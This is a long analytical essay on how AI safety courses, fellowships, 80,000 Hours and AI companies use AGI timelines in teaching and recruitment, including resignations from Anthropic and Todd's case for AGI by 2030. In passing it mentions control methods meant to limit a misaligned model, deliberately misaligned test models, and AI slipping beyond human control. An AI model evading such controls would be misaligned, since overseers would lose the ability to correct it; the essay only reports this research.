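BlueDot Impact, which runs the largest descendant of the Cambridge course, has trained 12,000 people. It spun out of EA Cambridge, as a former participant noted in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (Reynolds, 2023). BlueDot's readings include Helen Toner's essay *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short*, from her newsletter *Rising Tide*, which argues that even human-level AI in the 2030s should be a jarring prospect (Toner, 2025). By 2025, some sceptics expected human-level AI within 10 or 20 years, which had once counted as a short timeline.

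In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord chose Ege Erdil to represent long timelines, even though Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045, only 20 years away. One reader of Toner's essay objected that timelines had shortened mainly among people she knew in technology. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they had laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The physicists may have known little about AI, but the reader was right that Toner's sceptics did not represent experts as a whole. BlueDot's blurb for an audio version of the essay said that rapid AI progress had become the "mainstream expert consensus", which is too strong if "expert" includes the physicists.

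BlueDot Impact has taught the question of when AGI will arrive in different ways. In February 2026, the online version of *Unit 2*, its unit on the drivers of AI progress, required readings about disagreement. One of them, Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why Do People Disagree About When Powerful AI Will Arrive?*, treats it as an open question whether AGI is just around the corner or decades away. A version online in April required an essay by Toner and two pieces with titles about superintelligence and "the most important time in history". A different BlueDot course required *From GPT-4 to AGI*, which argues that AGI by 2027 is plausible.

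The strategy curriculum at MATS, a research fellowship based in Berkeley and London, also starts with how AGI might arise. Its optional readings include a paper arguing that financial markets don't expect AGI within 30 years, since long-term interest rates would be higher if they did.

| Course | Required reading on dates | Optional reading on dates |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo, 2022 | Biological anchors (Week 1) | Trends in computing power; a 2022 expert survey (Week 1) |
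| CUEA | Biological anchors (Week 1) | Karnofsky's overview of forecasts (Week 1) |
| *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* | Trends, and AI speeding up AI research (Week 3) | A critical essay on biological anchors (Week 3) |
| BlueDot Impact, February 2026 | Why experts disagree (Unit 2) | *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* and two other sceptical pieces (Unit 2) |
| BlueDot Impact, April 2026 | Toner's essay (Unit 2) | Pieces on *AI 2027* and on "AI as Normal Technology", a slower view (Unit 2) |
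| BlueDot Impact, another course | *From GPT-4 to AGI* (Unit 2) | *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (Unit 2) |
| MATS | A Metaculus question; biological anchors (Week 1) | The paper on financial markets (Week 1) |

When these courses include a direct argument for late dates, it is usually optional. That probably matters, since people on the 2021 course mostly skipped the exercises or saw little use in them, and their facilitators didn't bring them up. The February version of BlueDot's unit is a partial exception, because everyone had to read about both sides. An outline of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* that was online in September 2026 put a session called "Examining the objections" near the end of the fourth of five units, well after the unit on how fast AI is improving.

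### Whom to recruit if there are only two or three years

Some organisers concluded that short timelines should change whom they recruited. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025), a post based on ideas from a January workshop for organisers in Berkeley, argues that "fieldbuilding is on a deadline" because human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs. It recommends that groups favour graduate students and skilled researchers who could do something useful within two to three years, teach them in selective programmes, and prefer small gatherings to large events. It suggests that technically skilled students who would need longer could turn to AI governance, where there is less to learn before reaching the frontier.

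The post cites two forecasters. In November 2023, Cotra's median for the 99% milestone was late 2036, 13 years away. In January 2025 she wrote that AI was improving almost twice as fast as she had expected on tasks that take experts several hours. Daniel Kokotajlo gave 19% each to 2025 and 2026 and 12% to 2027, a total of 50% by the end of 2027. The horizon of two to three years fits only Kokotajlo's forecast, since halving the remaining wait until Cotra's median would still leave about six years.

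Some arguments still favour planning around the shorter forecast. A commenter on Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argued that most people should focus on short timelines, because those scenarios are riskier and it is easier to prepare for a world that has changed less. Organisers also have limited time, and MacAskill and Taylor's doubts about outreach to students apply to the short-timelines case.

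Younger students lose out, perhaps unnecessarily, judging by Kokotajlo's own numbers. A graduate student who is ready to contribute at the start of 2027 has a 62% chance of beginning before the milestone, compared with 44% for a first-year undergraduate who is ready at the start of 2029. The graduate student also gets two more years of work, but an unusually promising first-year could easily make up the difference.

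The plan also goes out of date quickly. The author rescaled Kokotajlo's probabilities, as Kokotajlo recommends, because 2024 was over. If 2026 also ends without the milestone, the same procedure moves the median to 2032 and raises the chance of arrival after 2035 from 24% to 39%. A group that turned away first-years in 2025 would then be short of the people it needed. The author partly allowed for this by advising groups to train successors because "timelines could be longer than you think".

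A commenter thought the author had overstated the advantage of graduate students. The commenter argued that people with little experience have often produced some of the best work in AI safety, so undergraduates may be the better choice even for a two-year window. The author found this encouraging, since undergraduates are easier to involve. People who accepted the same very short timeline could therefore disagree about whom to recruit, because they had different views of how quickly students learn.

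Organising can also hold back the organisers themselves. Another commenter regretted much of the time they had spent starting an AI safety club at college, because they could have used it to gain skills and experience in direct work. The author had already advised organisers who did useful research not to give it up for more organising.

The author also expected students to become more distressed as AI advanced, and thought that emotional support could become a group's most important function. The author humanely recommends social events unrelated to AI, visible breaks and friendships among the organisers. But a group may cause some of this distress itself if it tells eighteen-year-olds they have two or three years to be useful, then reserves its best programmes for other people.

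### What the application pages say about dates

Fellowships require far more time than reading groups, yet MATS makes little use of AGI timelines to attract applicants. Its *Summer 2026* page explains how 120 fellows will work with 100 mentors and covers visas, working hours and references at length, but it has no AGI forecast. The closest thing to one is a mentor's plan to work on what stands between the present and "where we want to be by AGI", which gives no year.

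Elsewhere MATS does call its cause urgent. In January 2026, three days before applications closed, MATS described it as "one of the world's most urgent and talent-constrained problems". MATS used nearly the same phrase in its call for the winter 2027 programme, where it also offered $6,400 a month, housing and meals. An undated listing on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist, *Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars*, describes it as the most urgent problem in the world, rather than one of the most urgent.

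"Talent-constrained" refers to a shortage of people. Someone who expected AGI in 2050 could agree with either version, so an applicant can't tell from them whether MATS's staff expect it in 2028. In the AI Futures Model, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2025) give a quantitative forecast but warn that predicting superhuman AI takes "much intuition and guesswork". Two MATS fellows helped to write it, but the forecast is not MATS's own.

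The student fellowships are similarly reserved about timelines. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team gets over a hundred applicants a semester and accepts about half. Its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* lists expert predictions and "when we can expect transformative impacts" as the first topic, but leaves the answer for the sessions. MAIA's *Get Involved* offers to help students understand why AI safety matters and what researchers and policymakers are doing about it.

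BlueDot uses a near date. Its recruitment page, BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, quotes Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic: "AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027." In early December 2026, that put the possible date little more than a year away. BlueDot offers no forecast of its own, and none of the other three leaders it quotes gives a later date or doubts this one. Anthropic also comes first in the page's list of places where former participants work. (Anthropic and other AI companies run their own fellowships too.)

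BlueDot quotes the forecast accurately, including the word "could". But the forecast comes from a man whose company is building the technology, and applicants don't see Erdil's forecast of 2045 beside it, although BlueDot's teaching material covers the disagreement. BlueDot has also advertised with the more balanced material. As part of a paid partnership, the website Clearer Thinking ran Hastings-Woodhouse's article on why people disagree, together with an invitation to take a free course.

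### Do newcomers just adopt their organisers' dates?

Newcomers to a field usually can't check a forecast, and in a reading group they have a strong reason to go along with the people who run it. Some participants in the 2021 course said that meeting others who didn't treat the subject as science fiction had helped them feel that the danger was real. This is the reverse of Yudkowsky's smoke-filled room example, since people find it easier to worry when the rest of the group is worried. But the group's agreement is poor evidence about when AGI will arrive, because its members chose to join.

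Someone who took the first round of the course commented that they had previously assumed any superintelligence would pursue large-scale goals, and had learned from one of Ngo's texts that this wasn't logically necessary. They noticed that all the required readings for that week in the revised course assumed such goals. Ngo called this a great point and changed one of the readings. The exchange was about goals, but a newcomer who reads only arguments for near dates could similarly pick up an assumption about timing. Another participant wanted more counter-arguments to the usual case for AI risk, and had heard that Stanford's group had added some.

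Other participants did weigh the evidence themselves. In November 2025, the student pranmod01 used *CAIAC Papers Week 8* to compare the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's argument that most technologies take decades to spread with METR's and Epoch AI's trends. The student couldn't tell which was the better guide and concluded that people should prepare for both short and long timelines. In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, a participant who works on science and innovation in Nigeria most valued the attention to incentives, coordination failures and institutional capacity, all of which matter regardless of when AGI arrives. People who publish their reflections are probably more independent than most, so these two examples don't show how common deference is.

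Organisers also defer to others. The short-timelines strategy described Cotra and Kokotajlo as highly respected voices, and reported that Cotra herself now deferred to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI. A first-year student who accepts an organiser's date may be several steps away from anyone who has worked with the evidence. Relying on specialists is reasonable, but if the student, the organiser and the strategy all give the same date, all three may be relying on the judgement of one group of engineers.

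One suggestion after the 2021 course was that facilitators should press participants to form explicit views and to separate what they knew from what they merely thought. Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List* comes closest to doing this for forecasts. It asks readers to identify the key assumptions in the AI Futures Model, enter their own values in its web version, and share the median they get for how quickly AI takes off. Readers still depend on the modellers' choice of what to include, but they can see which assumptions change the forecast date and by how much.

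## 2023–2026: How AI companies use near dates to recruit safety researchers

Some people go from these courses and fellowships to safety teams at AI companies, which also recruit directly. In July 2023, OpenAI put a near date in its hiring call. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade". The team would try to solve the core technical problems within four years, using 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. OpenAI told people who had succeeded in machine learning but never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch!"

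MIRI's appeals between 2015 and 2019 had been no more specific than "15 years away, or 150", and OpenAI was describing superintelligence, a more demanding milestone than AGI. OpenAI explained in a footnote that it chose the harder target because it was very uncertain how fast AI would develop over the next few years. The four years were a deadline for the research, not a forecast of superintelligence for July 2027, and OpenAI gave no probability that it would arrive "this decade".

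### What became of the 20%

The new team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then use huge amounts of computing power to scale up its work. The team would use AI to help people judge answers too difficult for them to check alone. It would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside the model, and train some models to be misaligned on purpose to see whether its tests detected them.

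The promise of computing power therefore mattered to prospective recruits at least as much as the date did. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, called the commitment the largest investment in alignment ever made, as AIwire reported in *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. The promise didn't include a share of any computing power OpenAI acquired later. If OpenAI used ten times as much over the four years as it had secured at the start, the team's share would be 2%.

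The team didn't get even that, about six people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024). Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote in a post on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Lichtenberg).

A researcher who changed fields in the summer of 2023 relied on OpenAI's prediction of when superintelligence could arrive and its promise of computing power for safety research. OpenAI could only partly control the arrival date, but it could decide how to allocate its own computers. It failed to keep the promise years before anyone could check the prediction.

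### Anthropic's dates

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had published *Core views on AI safety* (2023) four months before OpenAI's announcement. The company expected AI to have an effect comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, starting "perhaps in the coming decade". It based this mainly on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computation. Computation for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and training them still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so there was room for further growth.

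The company hedged this more than OpenAI hedged its hiring call. It noted that nearly everyone who had called their own work one of the biggest developments in history had been wrong, "often laughably so". It thought its picture of rapid progress was more likely to be right than wrong, but said its work on AI development might have biased its judgment.

Two years later, Anthropic gave a much nearer date. In a submission to the White House on 6 March 2025, it wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (Anthropic, 2025). It defined powerful AI as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can use a computer as a remote worker does, work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. This version of AGI doesn't require AI to do every job, but few people could meet its standard for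 intellectual work.

On its website, Anthropic summarised the same recommendations and wrote that it expected powerful AI systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The summary turned "could" into "will" and shortened the period by most of a year. Someone who thought there was a 15% chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 could reasonably have used the submission's wording, but not the website's. Elsewhere in the submission, Anthropic stated without qualification that powerful AI would be built "during this Administration", which runs until January 2029. Its formal position was therefore confident that powerful AI would arrive by January 2029, but tentative about 2027.

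In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that powerful AI could be two years away, Semafor reported. That is about a year later than the date on the website, but it is consistent with the submission, since "as soon as" gives only the earliest date.

People thinking of joining the field can come across Anthropic's dates through other organisations, even though the 2023 strategy statement and the 2025 recommendations are not job advertisements. BlueDot, for example, quotes Amodei on its recruitment page. *Core views* also gives safety researchers a reason to choose Anthropic over a university, whatever they think of the date, because it argues that many of the most important experiments need the largest models.

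### Google DeepMind asks for people who think AGI might be near

Google DeepMind's safety team advertised several jobs in July 2026 without naming a year for AGI. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) try to attract applicants mainly with the work itself. They say the team has access to frontier models and plenty of computing power, and that Google's reputation gives its safety decisions more influence on policy than other companies' decisions have. They also think much of the team's work might not have happened otherwise.

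The team mentions AGI timelines when describing the people it wants to hire. It says its members are "bought into the idea that AGI might come soon" and think they have a responsibility to do something about the danger, though it acknowledges that they disagree significantly about the details and the best plan. It asks applicants whose careers don't already show this concern to explain why they want to move into the work.

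"Might come soon" is weaker than either of Anthropic's statements and gives no year or probability. Farquhar and Shah write more urgently about the team's control methods, which are meant to limit the damage a misaligned model could do. They expect safety to depend on these methods "in the near future".

Google's formal advertisement for one of the jobs, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), requires a degree or equivalent experience, three years of software or machine-learning work, and experience with research teams. Neither the minimum nor the preferred qualifications include a view about when AGI will arrive.

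| Text | Wording about time | Does it invite applications? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, strategy statement, March 2023 | Enormous impact "perhaps in the coming decade" | No |
| OpenAI, Superalignment announcement, July 2023 | Superintelligence "could arrive this decade" | Yes |
| Anthropic, submission to the White House, March 2025 | Powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | No |
| Anthropic, website summary of its recommendations | Powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | No |
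| Farquhar and Shah, Google DeepMind hiring post, July 2026 | AGI "might come soon" | Yes |

Safety teams have good reason to hire people who care about their purpose. Someone who expects AGI in 2090 might be unhappy spending three years on defences against it. But this selection makes a team's agreement about timelines poor evidence of when AGI will arrive, as it does in student groups, whose members choose to join.

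### A forecast by the people building it

Charities may gain donations and recruits by saying AGI is near, but AI companies have more to gain. By September 2026, Anthropic was reportedly aiming to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing a listing at more than $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Investors will pay more for a company that may have Nobel-level AI in two years than for one that may have it in thirty. Near dates also give customers a reason to sign up early.

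AI companies also present near dates to governments. In the submission that contained its forecast, Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027 and wanted federal agencies to use AI wherever staff process text, images, audio or video. Both requests would help Anthropic's business and are more persuasive if powerful AI is close. Anthropic also asked for stronger government testing of AI models, including its own, so commercial advantage doesn't explain the whole document.

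404 Media noted that many critics of the AI industry regard its warnings as self-serving because they make the companies seem more valuable and powerful. This criticism is more convincing when applied to predictions of when AGI will arrive than to warnings about its dangers. An investor might be excited to read that AI will outperform Nobel laureates by 2027, but would hardly welcome a warning that it might kill everyone. Nolan points out that both companies will have to disclose risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones, before they list their shares. A company could therefore have commercial reasons to exaggerate how soon AGI will arrive while playing down how dangerous it is.

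The companies also help to determine when AGI arrives. MIRI's 2017 estimate had almost no effect on whether AGI would exist by 2035, but Anthropic's forecast for 2027 is partly a statement of what the company intends to build. It resembles a construction firm's completion date. The firm knows more than outsiders because its staff can see the unfinished parts, but it also has customers to satisfy, and builders often finish late. Such a forecast is useful evidence for applicants, but it isn't an independent estimate.

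### The case for being inside

The companies' reasons for joining a safety team can be combined into an argument for joining now. If AGI is close, then within a few years a handful of companies will probably make the most important decisions about how to train, test and release it. Only their employees will have full access to the newest models and know how they were made. New recruits need time to learn the systems and earn their colleagues' trust, so anyone who wants to influence those decisions should join before the companies start making them.

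*Core views* supports the argument about access to large models. Anthropic expected some dangers to appear only in models near the human level, and some safety methods to work only on large models. It also wanted to learn how those methods change as models grow, and to be able to prove when a model is dangerous. A university group with a small model can't easily do any of this.

The expected date of AGI determines how long a recruit can wait before joining a company. A student can take a five-year PhD first if the median estimate is thirty years away, but if it is three years away, AGI will more likely than not arrive before the student finishes.

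The weak point is the assumption that employees can influence their company. Leike and Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, led the company's alignment work, yet their team reportedly never received the computing power OpenAI had publicly promised. A newly hired engineer would have far less influence. In 2023, Anthropic planned to commit publicly not to develop models beyond certain capabilities unless it could meet safety standards. In February 2026 it abandoned a unilateral commitment in its policy on this subject, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Someone who joined because of such a promise would have had to reconsider staying.

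Researchers can be useful without influencing the company's strategy. They can find a flaw in a model before its release, publish a method that other companies adopt, or train people outside the company. Farquhar and Shah encourage their team to advise outside researchers, and say that many of the people it has advised now work full-time on safety at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere.

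### Does joining speed up the race?

The main objection is that recruits may help the company build AGI sooner, because safety research often makes models more useful. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, aligns models but also makes them easier to sell. In *Core views*, Anthropic acknowledged that people in the field debate whether developing RLHF "really" was safety research, and answered that it was. Both sides have a point, because the same work can make a model better behaved and bring in money for the next one.

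Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, made a broader criticism of that document in his public note *Anthropic*. He objected that it never discusses the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders and employees, all of whom would face great pressure to accelerate. Anthropic did discuss the danger that safety-motivated research could speed up the release of dangerous systems, and it admitted that it might be biased. But it didn't explain why its staff would resist the financial pressure, and the proposed share listing has made that omission more important.

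The disagreement depends on how much a researcher who joins an AI company brings AGI forward, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 2,000 people work on AI safety, all equally productive, and that one of them, who works outside the AI companies, is considering joining one three years before AGI. Access to better models would double her output, so she would add three person-years of work. But if AGI arrives a day earlier, the field loses 2,000 days of work, or about 5.5 person-years. Her move would therefore do more harm than good if it brought AGI forward by more than about 13 hours.

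A single employee usually makes very little difference to when AGI arrives, so even thirteen hours can be a generous limit. If a company with 3,000 staff brings AGI forward by a year, the average employee accounts for about three hours of that. On these invented figures, the move is worthwhile unless she speeds the company up more than four times as much as the average employee does. If access would raise her output by only 20%, the limit falls to a little over two and a half hours, and even an average contribution to speed would cancel the benefit.

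So applicants should ask how much more they could achieve inside the company than outside, and whether their work would also improve its products. Testing models for dangerous behaviour may slow releases, while developing a better version of RLHF may well speed them up. These two questions leave out any influence applicants might have on the company's decisions and the credibility that a respected safety team gives its employer, which could matter more.

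Staff at several companies can each believe that theirs is the safest place for AGI to be built, but at most one group can be right. Jessica Taylor heard a similar argument in 2019, that "we" must build AGI first because others would do it carelessly. If everyone reasons this way, each company hires more people and moves faster in response to the others, and AGI becomes more likely to arrive by the near date.

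### Crunch time

Jacob Coxon made this objection when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In a thread reproduced by NDTV, he wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so "they must do it themselves, despite the risk".

Coxon objected more to the AI race than to Anthropic's conduct. He told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and that he didn't think it was cutting corners on safety (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). But he feared that competition would eventually force it to. He also thought exaggerated fears of OpenAI and China sometimes helped staff justify pressing ahead.

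He also told WIRED that colleagues had called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". He told the *Wall Street Journal* that such language had become common and that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. This language is considerably more urgent than DeepMind's "might come soon" or OpenAI's "this decade".

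If Coxon's account is right, some staff are more alarmed in private than the companies' hiring texts suggest. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. These statements are better evidence of how worried staff are than of when they expect AGI. "Crunch time" could mean that AGI will arrive within two years, or that decisions made in those two years will shape what happens when it arrives later.

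Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its valuation. He still had shares in OpenAI. He also had less time to learn how Anthropic works than "three years at both companies" might suggest, but several people who had been there longer supported him.

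Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that staff there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

Hubinger's timescale is easy to confuse with Coxon's. Coxon had written that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", around 2030, whereas Hubinger's ten years run until 2036. Axios's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) introduced both as a warning about "this decade".

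Hubinger's figure only sets a minimum for an AGI forecast. AI can't kill everyone by 2036 unless AI capable of doing so exists by then, so he must think there is more than a 10% chance that it will. If he also thought that such an AI had a one in five chance of killing everyone by 2036, he would have to put the chance of its arriving by then at more than 50%. He didn't say how likely he thinks such an AI would be to kill everyone, so nobody can work out his timeline from his reply.

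According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary, but Amodei wrote in an essay published that week that pacing development "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Coxon also used the near date to appeal to researchers at AI companies, asking them to think about what the next few years would feel like and whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions". His appeal relied on the same belief that the companies use in recruitment, that people inside will matter most in a short critical period. But he wanted researchers to use their position to change the race, and he was leaving the industry himself.

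MacAskill and Taylor's preference for experienced people when time is short applies here too. DeepMind's hiring process usually takes at least a couple of months, so someone who applied in December 2026 might start in March 2027. If Coxon's colleagues were right about "the next year or two", the new hire would have six to eighteen months of crunch time left. A researcher who already knows how to test frontier models could do a lot in that time, but a graduate who needs a year of training might only just be ready when it ended.

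## 2025–2026: 80,000 Hours reorganises around AGI by 2030

In March 2025, after almost a decade of relying on surveys and other people's forecasts, 80,000 Hours included its own date in its career advice. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, it said it was "plausible" that AI companies would develop AGI by 2030, and that its new work would aim to help people make the arrival of AGI go well. It added that AGI by then was "far from guaranteed", but that five years earlier most of its staff would have predicted a much later date.

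80,000 Hours had two other reasons: laws and norms for AGI were not yet in place, so people could still influence them, and it thought it could help more people to do so. The claim about laws depends less on 2030 than it seems to, because a legislature can settle the rules years before a technology arrives. AI had been at the top of 80,000 Hours' list of problems since 2016, so its ranking stayed the same, but the share of effort that went to other problems changed.

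### What changed for readers

The reorganisation affected articles most. 80,000 Hours told readers to assume that it wouldn't publish new ones on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. Its existing articles on other causes would stay online, though it might promote them less. Its podcast had covered a wide variety of subjects, but 80,000 Hours would now need a stronger reason to record an episode on something other than AI, such as a guest who would bring in a large audience. One-to-one advice changed less because advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI. The job board would still list jobs outside AI, but they would have to meet a higher standard. 80,000 Hours kept them because adding a listing takes little time away from its work on AI.

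Staff would choose work based on how much it would help AI go better, rather than how closely it was related to AI. Work on engineered pandemics could therefore qualify, since AI may make them easier to cause. 80,000 Hours also said that not everyone who wanted to do the most good should work on AI.

80,000 Hours kept one general project, its career guide, which it was under contract to publish as a book. The text was nearly ready, and the organisation expected the book to widen its audience. The guide explains its views on AI but also helps readers to choose between problems for themselves. The organisation is named after the length of a career, 40 years of 2,000 hours each. When staff considered a separate website for AI, one of them suggested the name "10,000 Hours", which is five years' work, or about the time left until 2030.

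### Todd's argument

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025) that four things had driven recent AI progress and would probably all continue until at least 2028. By AGI he meant, roughly, AI that matches people at most knowledge work.

The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge amount of data. The computing power used to train leading models had grown more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms let the same amount of computing power achieve about three times as much each year. Together, these give about twelvefold annual growth in "effective" computing power. Going from GPT-2, which could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, to GPT-4 took an increase of about 300,000-fold. At twelvefold a year, another increase of that size would take about five years from GPT-4's release in 2023, ending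 in 2028. Todd expected such a model to cost about $10 billion to train, and Google, Microsoft and Meta each earned several times that in annual profit.

The second driver is reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a computer can check. Developers give the model a mathematics problem, let it write out its reasoning, and adjust it to reason more like that whenever the answer is right. In 2023, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on a set of science questions written for people with PhDs in the subject. By late 2024, OpenAI's o1, trained this way, got 70% of them right, about as many as the PhDs. The Chinese company DeepSeek probably spent only about $1 million on this stage of training its own reasoning model, so larger companies could spend a thousand times as much.

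The third is longer reasoning. Todd estimated that GPT-4o could usefully reason for about a minute and o1 for the equivalent of an hour. OpenAI had shown that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as it reasoned for longer.

The fourth driver is agents, models with memory and tools that let them carry out a long series of steps. A small gain in reliability at each step can greatly improve their success on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task about 12% of the time, but at 99% per step it succeeds about 82% of the time. Todd was least sure about agents. His main evidence was METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, which would reach several weeks by the end of 2028 if the trend continued.

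### Why 2030 in particular

Todd thought the growth driving AI progress would run into limits between 2028 and 2032. Another tenfold increase in training after the $10 billion models would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. AI chips were on course to use 4% of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many would use 40%. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes all the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce five times as many but would struggle to produce fifty times as many. The number of AI researchers also couldn't double every one to three years for long. Progress would slow unless AI was by then earning enough to pay for its own development or doing much of the research.

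So Todd thought AGI would probably either arrive by around 2030 or take considerably longer, rather than being about equally likely in each of the next few decades. For example, if AGI has an 11% chance of arriving each year from 2025 to 2030, the total chance over that period is about 50%. If the yearly chance then stays the same, AGI has an 84% chance of existing by the end of 2040. If the yearly chance instead falls to 4% after 2030, the figure is 67%, and if AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2031, the median wait from then is another 17 years.

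That pattern supports two quite different career plans. One is to do work that pays off before 2030, since so much of the probability lies there. The other is to spend those years learning, because if 2030 passes without AGI, people will probably have a long time to use what they learned. A student who expects to become useful only in 2031 would be too late for the early half of the forecast but could still contribute in most of the rest.

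Todd seems to have overstated how sharply progress would slow after 2030, and therefore how much longer AGI would take. He wrote that if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grew by 50% a year instead of threefold, a jump like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5. Threefold growth in both is ninefold a year, or about 243-fold in two and a half years. Growth of 50% in both is 2.25-fold a year, which reaches 243-fold in about seven years. That is still a severe slowdown, but it makes AGI in the 2030s more likely than a 14-year wait would. When he revised the article, Todd wrote that two years' progress might stretch to between five and seven, which fits the shorter calculation.

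Todd also gave what he considered the best argument against AGI by 2030. AI might become superhuman at well-defined tasks but stay poor at long, messy ones, because nobody can quickly check the results and reinforcement learning therefore gets little feedback. Much knowledge work is long and messy. If coding takes half of a software engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer's output still less than doubles. AI companies might then earn too little to pay for larger models, and progress would slow after about 2028. Todd's main reply was METR's trend, in which models were already completing longer and longer tasks.

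### How confident was 80,000 Hours?

Late in the article, Todd put the chance of AI having transformative effects by around 2030 at "50:50", though his estimate could vary between 30% and 80% depending on the day. In his conclusion he made a weaker claim, that it was "clearly overconfident" to put the chance of AGI before 2030 below 10%.

Todd's 50% estimate was mostly about AI that could contribute meaningfully to AI research. He thought AI that could do almost all remote work more cheaply than a person might well take longer. A reader who combined the title with the 50% could therefore think he gave AGI in that stronger sense a higher probability than he did. The title by itself doesn't overstate his view, because people can make a case for something they think has an even chance. Early in the audio version, he said he definitely didn't think AGI by 2030 was guaranteed.

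Other texts used "could", including the career primer *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do*, which has a section headed "Why AGI could be here by 2030". The primer suggested that people who couldn't change careers yet might donate, spread clear thinking about the issue or prepare to switch. In June 2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) told its newsletter subscribers that there was "a good chance that AGI won't be here by 2030" and that some people thought it could still be decades away. The primer put the number of subscribers at over 500,000.

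| Text | Wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy announcement, March 2025 | AGI by 2030 is "plausible" but "far from guaranteed" | None |
| Todd's article, title | "The case for AGI by 2030" | None |
| Todd's article, scenarios | Transformative AI by around 2030, or a slowdown | 50%, varying from 30% to 80% |
| Todd's article, conclusion | Below 10% is "clearly overconfident" | At least 10% |
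| Career primer, heading | AGI "could be here by 2030" | None |
| Newsletter, June 2025 | "A good chance" of no AGI by 2030 | None |

The announcement is consistent with all of Todd's numbers but sounds milder than most of them. If the rest of the staff agreed with him, 80,000 Hours could have written "about as likely as not". But Todd was writing for himself, and the announcement gave no staff median or range, although staff had answered a survey about AI risk two years earlier. Readers considering a career change had to guess whether "plausible" meant 10% or 50%.

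In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the announcement, a staff member at 80,000 Hours told a critic that the website "doesn't really fully reflect the urgency we believe is warranted". Another thought that it didn't represent the possibility of short timelines well, even though it claimed to tell people what they needed to know to have a high-impact career. 80,000 Hours also thanked people in the movement for pressing it on whether its plans matched its beliefs about timelines. So by early 2025, at least, its career advice conveyed less urgency than some of its staff felt. The comments don't show how long that had been true.

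### Objections from readers

The most detailed objection came from a Forum reader who found 80,000 Hours' new direction valuable and even exciting, but was sad to lose an adviser that had helped people into many causes over thirteen years. The reader argued that newer and smaller projects couldn't quickly replace its reputation, its place in search results or the trust it had built up, and wanted it to keep a small version of the old service and launch the AI work under another name.

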